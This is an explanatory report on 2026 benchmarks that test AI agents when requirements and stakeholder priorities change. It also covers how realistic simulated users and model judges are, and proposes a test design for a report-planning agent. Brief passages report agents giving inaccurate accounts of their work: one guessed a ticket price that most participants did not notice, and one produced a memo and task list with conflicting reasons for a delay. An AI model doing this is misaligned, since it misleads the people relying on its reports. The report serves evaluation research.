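GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 are old models now, and later tests cover parts of the same problem. *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 650 office procedures, such as moving records between business programs, to compare planning everything in advance with deciding step by step. Deciding step by step was more accurate for every model, by 41 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 15 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9 for Claude Opus 5.

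This seems to contradict the result from Manager Agent Gym, but the tasks differ. The *AgentOrch* models used software tools directly and had no human workers to wait for. The models that planned in advance also had to write the plan before seeing the actual inputs. Deciding step by step worked better, but it took about 23 times as many calls to the model. None of the procedures involved a change of priorities.

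*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) is closer to the market report. It rebuilds 11 real projects, including a refinancing, an audit and an interior design job, and was developed with 13 experts. New material or client feedback arrives 2 to 15 times per project, and agents have to build on their own earlier files. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the final package, with 65.0 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 63.7. All seven systems tested scored 11 to 19 points lower on the final package than on the individual subtasks.

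Some of the failures look like incomplete responses to a change. In one project, the decision register still marked a design decision as active after the client had replaced it. In another, the closing memo and the task list gave different reasons for the work being held up. But every system received feedback on the same schedule, so the scores can't show how much harm the changes did.

### Requirements at the start or in stages

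Software projects offer a cleaner comparison because automatic tests can check every requirement at every stage. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, published in October 2026, Feng, Wu and colleagues gave 12 models the same 61 programming tasks in three ways, with identical final requirements and tests each time.

| How the agent received the requirements | Average success, 12 models | GPT-6 Astra |
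|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 40.3% | 59.0% |
| In stages | 51.6% | 68.9% |
| In stages, with reports of failures | 64.1% | 72.1% |

Agents did better when they learned the requirements gradually, but this doesn't show that changing priorities are harmless. Each new request gave the agent another full turn to work on the code, so the staged runs also allowed more work. More importantly, later requirements added to earlier ones and never reversed them. By contrast, when the market report's stakeholder moves from quality to speed, some of the earlier work no longer helps.

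The study also measured damage to earlier work. When Feng and colleagues rechecked requirements that had already passed, 11.4% failed. After a failure report, agents got everything working again within two attempts in only 15.4% of cases. Both figures are further reasons to do a final check of the work a planner meant to keep.

*EvoCode-Bench*, which Shen, Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, does include reversals. It has 26 tasks divided into 227 rounds, and every task contains at least one correction and one request that conflicts with an earlier one. The researchers compared how agents did in a given round when they continued from their own earlier code and when they started from a correct solution to all the previous rounds. They did not test giving agents all the requirements at the start.

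| Model | From its own earlier work | From a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.0 | 76.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0 | 78.9 |

Most of the 13 agents scored 22 to 40 points lower out of 100 when they continued from their own work than when they started from the correct solution, even though they had four attempts from their own work and only one from the correct solution. Agents could pass 57% of the rounds they had failed in their own code when they started from the correct solution instead. The pass rate fell from 46.7% in the first round to 21.3% in the fifth. However, a run ended at its first failure and all its later rounds counted as failures, so the decline doesn't show that later requests were harder.

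Agents' success also depended on the kind of request. In early rounds, they passed 43.2% of requests that extended the program, 31.9% of those that corrected it and 25.0% of those that conflicted with an earlier request, though the differences shrank in later rounds. Changing the relative priority of speed and quality resembles a conflicting request more than an extension, so tests that only add requirements probably overstate how well a planner would cope with such a change.

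### A test that separates noticing from replanning

A tester can isolate the effect of a change by saving a job partway through and continuing it from identical copies, as *SWE-Shift* does for code. For the market report, the tester could save the job on days one, four and seven, then continue each copy in a different way:

1. Nothing changes.
2. The stakeholder makes a remark that the planner should ignore, such as "I'll be glad when this is done".
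3. The stakeholder's weights change by a small, medium or large amount, and the stakeholder only hints at it.
4. The weights change by the same amounts, and the stakeholder states the new ones outright.

Stating some changes outright separates poor replanning from failure to notice a change. When the planner is given the new weights, its regret measures how badly it replans. Any extra regret when it gets only hints measures what it loses by failing to notice the change.

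The sizes should be chosen so that the right response differs. These are the totals for the options that remain at the end of day four:

| New weights for speed, cost and quality | Finish Thorough | Trimmed analysis | Short report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | **0.595** | 0.513 | 0.427 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.445 | **0.482** | 0.458 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.295 | 0.451 | **0.489** |

A planner that switches to the short report whenever speed becomes more important would be right only in the last case. The right response also depends on the date. If the planner switched on day seven, the short report would arrive on day eight, barely ahead of the full one, so the planner should finish Thorough even if the weights move to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

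The unchanged copies show how often the planner switches for no reason and how much its results vary by chance. The copies with a remark show whether it overreacts. Tests of this kind of restraint are rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found no preference benchmark that gives credit for correctly declining to apply a preference the agent once held. It also warns that an agent can apply a preference too broadly, such as by treating a liking for fast checkout as permission to skip confirming a purchase. A tester should check that the planner does not apply "speed first" too broadly in the same way.

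For each run, the tester should record:

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Regret | Compare the result with the informed planner's, using the weights at delivery |
| Questions asked | Count them and their attention cost, before and after the change |
| Delay before adapting | Time from the first sign of the change to the first new instruction, and to the moment the last worker leaves the old plan |
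| Valid work lost | Hours spent on parts that were still useful but that the planner deleted or had someone redo |
| Unnecessary switches | Count changes of plan in the copies where nothing changed or the stakeholder made only a remark |
| Broken limits | List any budget, deadline or working-hours limit that the new plan exceeds |
| Leftovers | List files and instructions that still follow the old priorities |

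It is better to report these measures separately, because an average could make a flawed planner look good. For example, a planner can adapt quickly by asking about priorities after every message or by reacting to every hint, but the first approach will exhaust the stakeholder and the second will cause unnecessary switches.

With three dates and eight copies per date, ten repeats take 240 runs. That is enough to reveal large failures, but if a planner switches in about half of the ten runs of one kind, the standard error on that rate is 16 percentage points. With a hundred repeats, it falls to 5. The tester should also save several versions of the job at each date, since results from a single saved job may depend on something unusual in its first few days.

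### How far to trust a simulated stakeholder

Most tests use a language model to play the stakeholder, because running hundreds of jobs with real stakeholders would be impractical. To check how realistic this is, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent, then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*).

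The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people as customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, reaching 77.8% with some of the strongest. The simulated customers were easier to deal with because they gave more information at the start and seldom complained. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of those from people. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and in a small trial, instructing a model to behave more like a person made it less realistic overall.

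A test of whether a planner notices changing priorities can mislead if the simulated stakeholders are more explicit than real ones. A simulated stakeholder may say that its priorities have moved from quality to speed, while a real one may just write "any news?" and leave the planner to work out what they mean. A planner could therefore pass the test and still miss most changes at work.

The choice of model to play the customer also affects the agent's score. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept the agent the same and changed only this model. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, a gap large enough to change which of two planners looks better.

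Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Among the Americans, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulation predicted results less accurately for the second group. On tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39% of the time with Americans, and on tasks where it always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. Part of the second difference may be an artefact, because they sorted the tasks by the results of five simulated runs, and the agent probably failed all five runs of some tasks by chance.

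A tester can make a simulated stakeholder more realistic by basing its behaviour on data from people. Li and colleagues did this for *HorizonBench*, using their 13-week study to set how preferences change in the simulation. To test a project planner, a tester could use a company's records of how stakeholders have changed their minds, including the messages they sent.

### Model judges

Language models often score the results too, and they seem fairly reliable when the criteria are specific. In *DeliverBench*, the judge agreed with experts on 446 of 478 decisions (93.3%), although these all concerned one system's work on three projects. *SlackBench* (2026), which tests agents on collaborative software projects, reports that its judge agreed with human reviewers on 95.8% of 264 decisions.

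If 5 of a report's 100 criteria concern the new priorities, a judge could get all five wrong and still have 95% overall agreement with the experts. A tester should therefore measure agreement separately on the criteria that the change affects.

Model judges are less accurate when rating how an interaction felt. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did and overestimated how willing people would be to use it again. GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

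The automatic checks often disagreed with users, who rated as successful 71% of the interactions that failed, and as unsuccessful or only partly successful 33% of those that passed. The checks looked for one correct final state in a database, but a half-finished report usually has several acceptable outcomes. A planner's test should therefore score each option instead of looking for a single right answer.

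### What human studies add

People change their minds in ways that a script would probably leave out. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a small study of people using an AI agent on the web, several participants changed their goals after seeing partial or complete results. Some added items to a food order once they saw the menu, and others wanted the output in a different format. One participant noticed that the agent had returned only five of the six relevant recipes, but decided that was "probably good enough". Participants also asked to see more clearly how a revised plan differed from the old one, which a simulated stakeholder is unlikely to request unprompted.

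But people miss errors too. On one task, the agent guessed a ticket price in six attempts, and only three participants noticed. In a follow-up with 12 employees of a technology company, participants recognised between 39% and 65% of the incorrect results, depending on how the researchers summarised the agent's work. Human studies are therefore better for finding out what people want than for catching factual errors, which a tester should check separately.

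Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking of agents holds. For a planner, that smaller set should include some reports that the participants actually need. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants played customers whose wants were set by written instructions. People who need the report can change priorities for their own reasons, but the tester can't then rerun the same job with the same person and no change. The tester can instead randomly assign participants to see a draft on day three or only at the end, and ask everyone about their priorities in the same way at the start and at delivery. Any effect of the early draft on what people want will then appear as a difference between the two groups.
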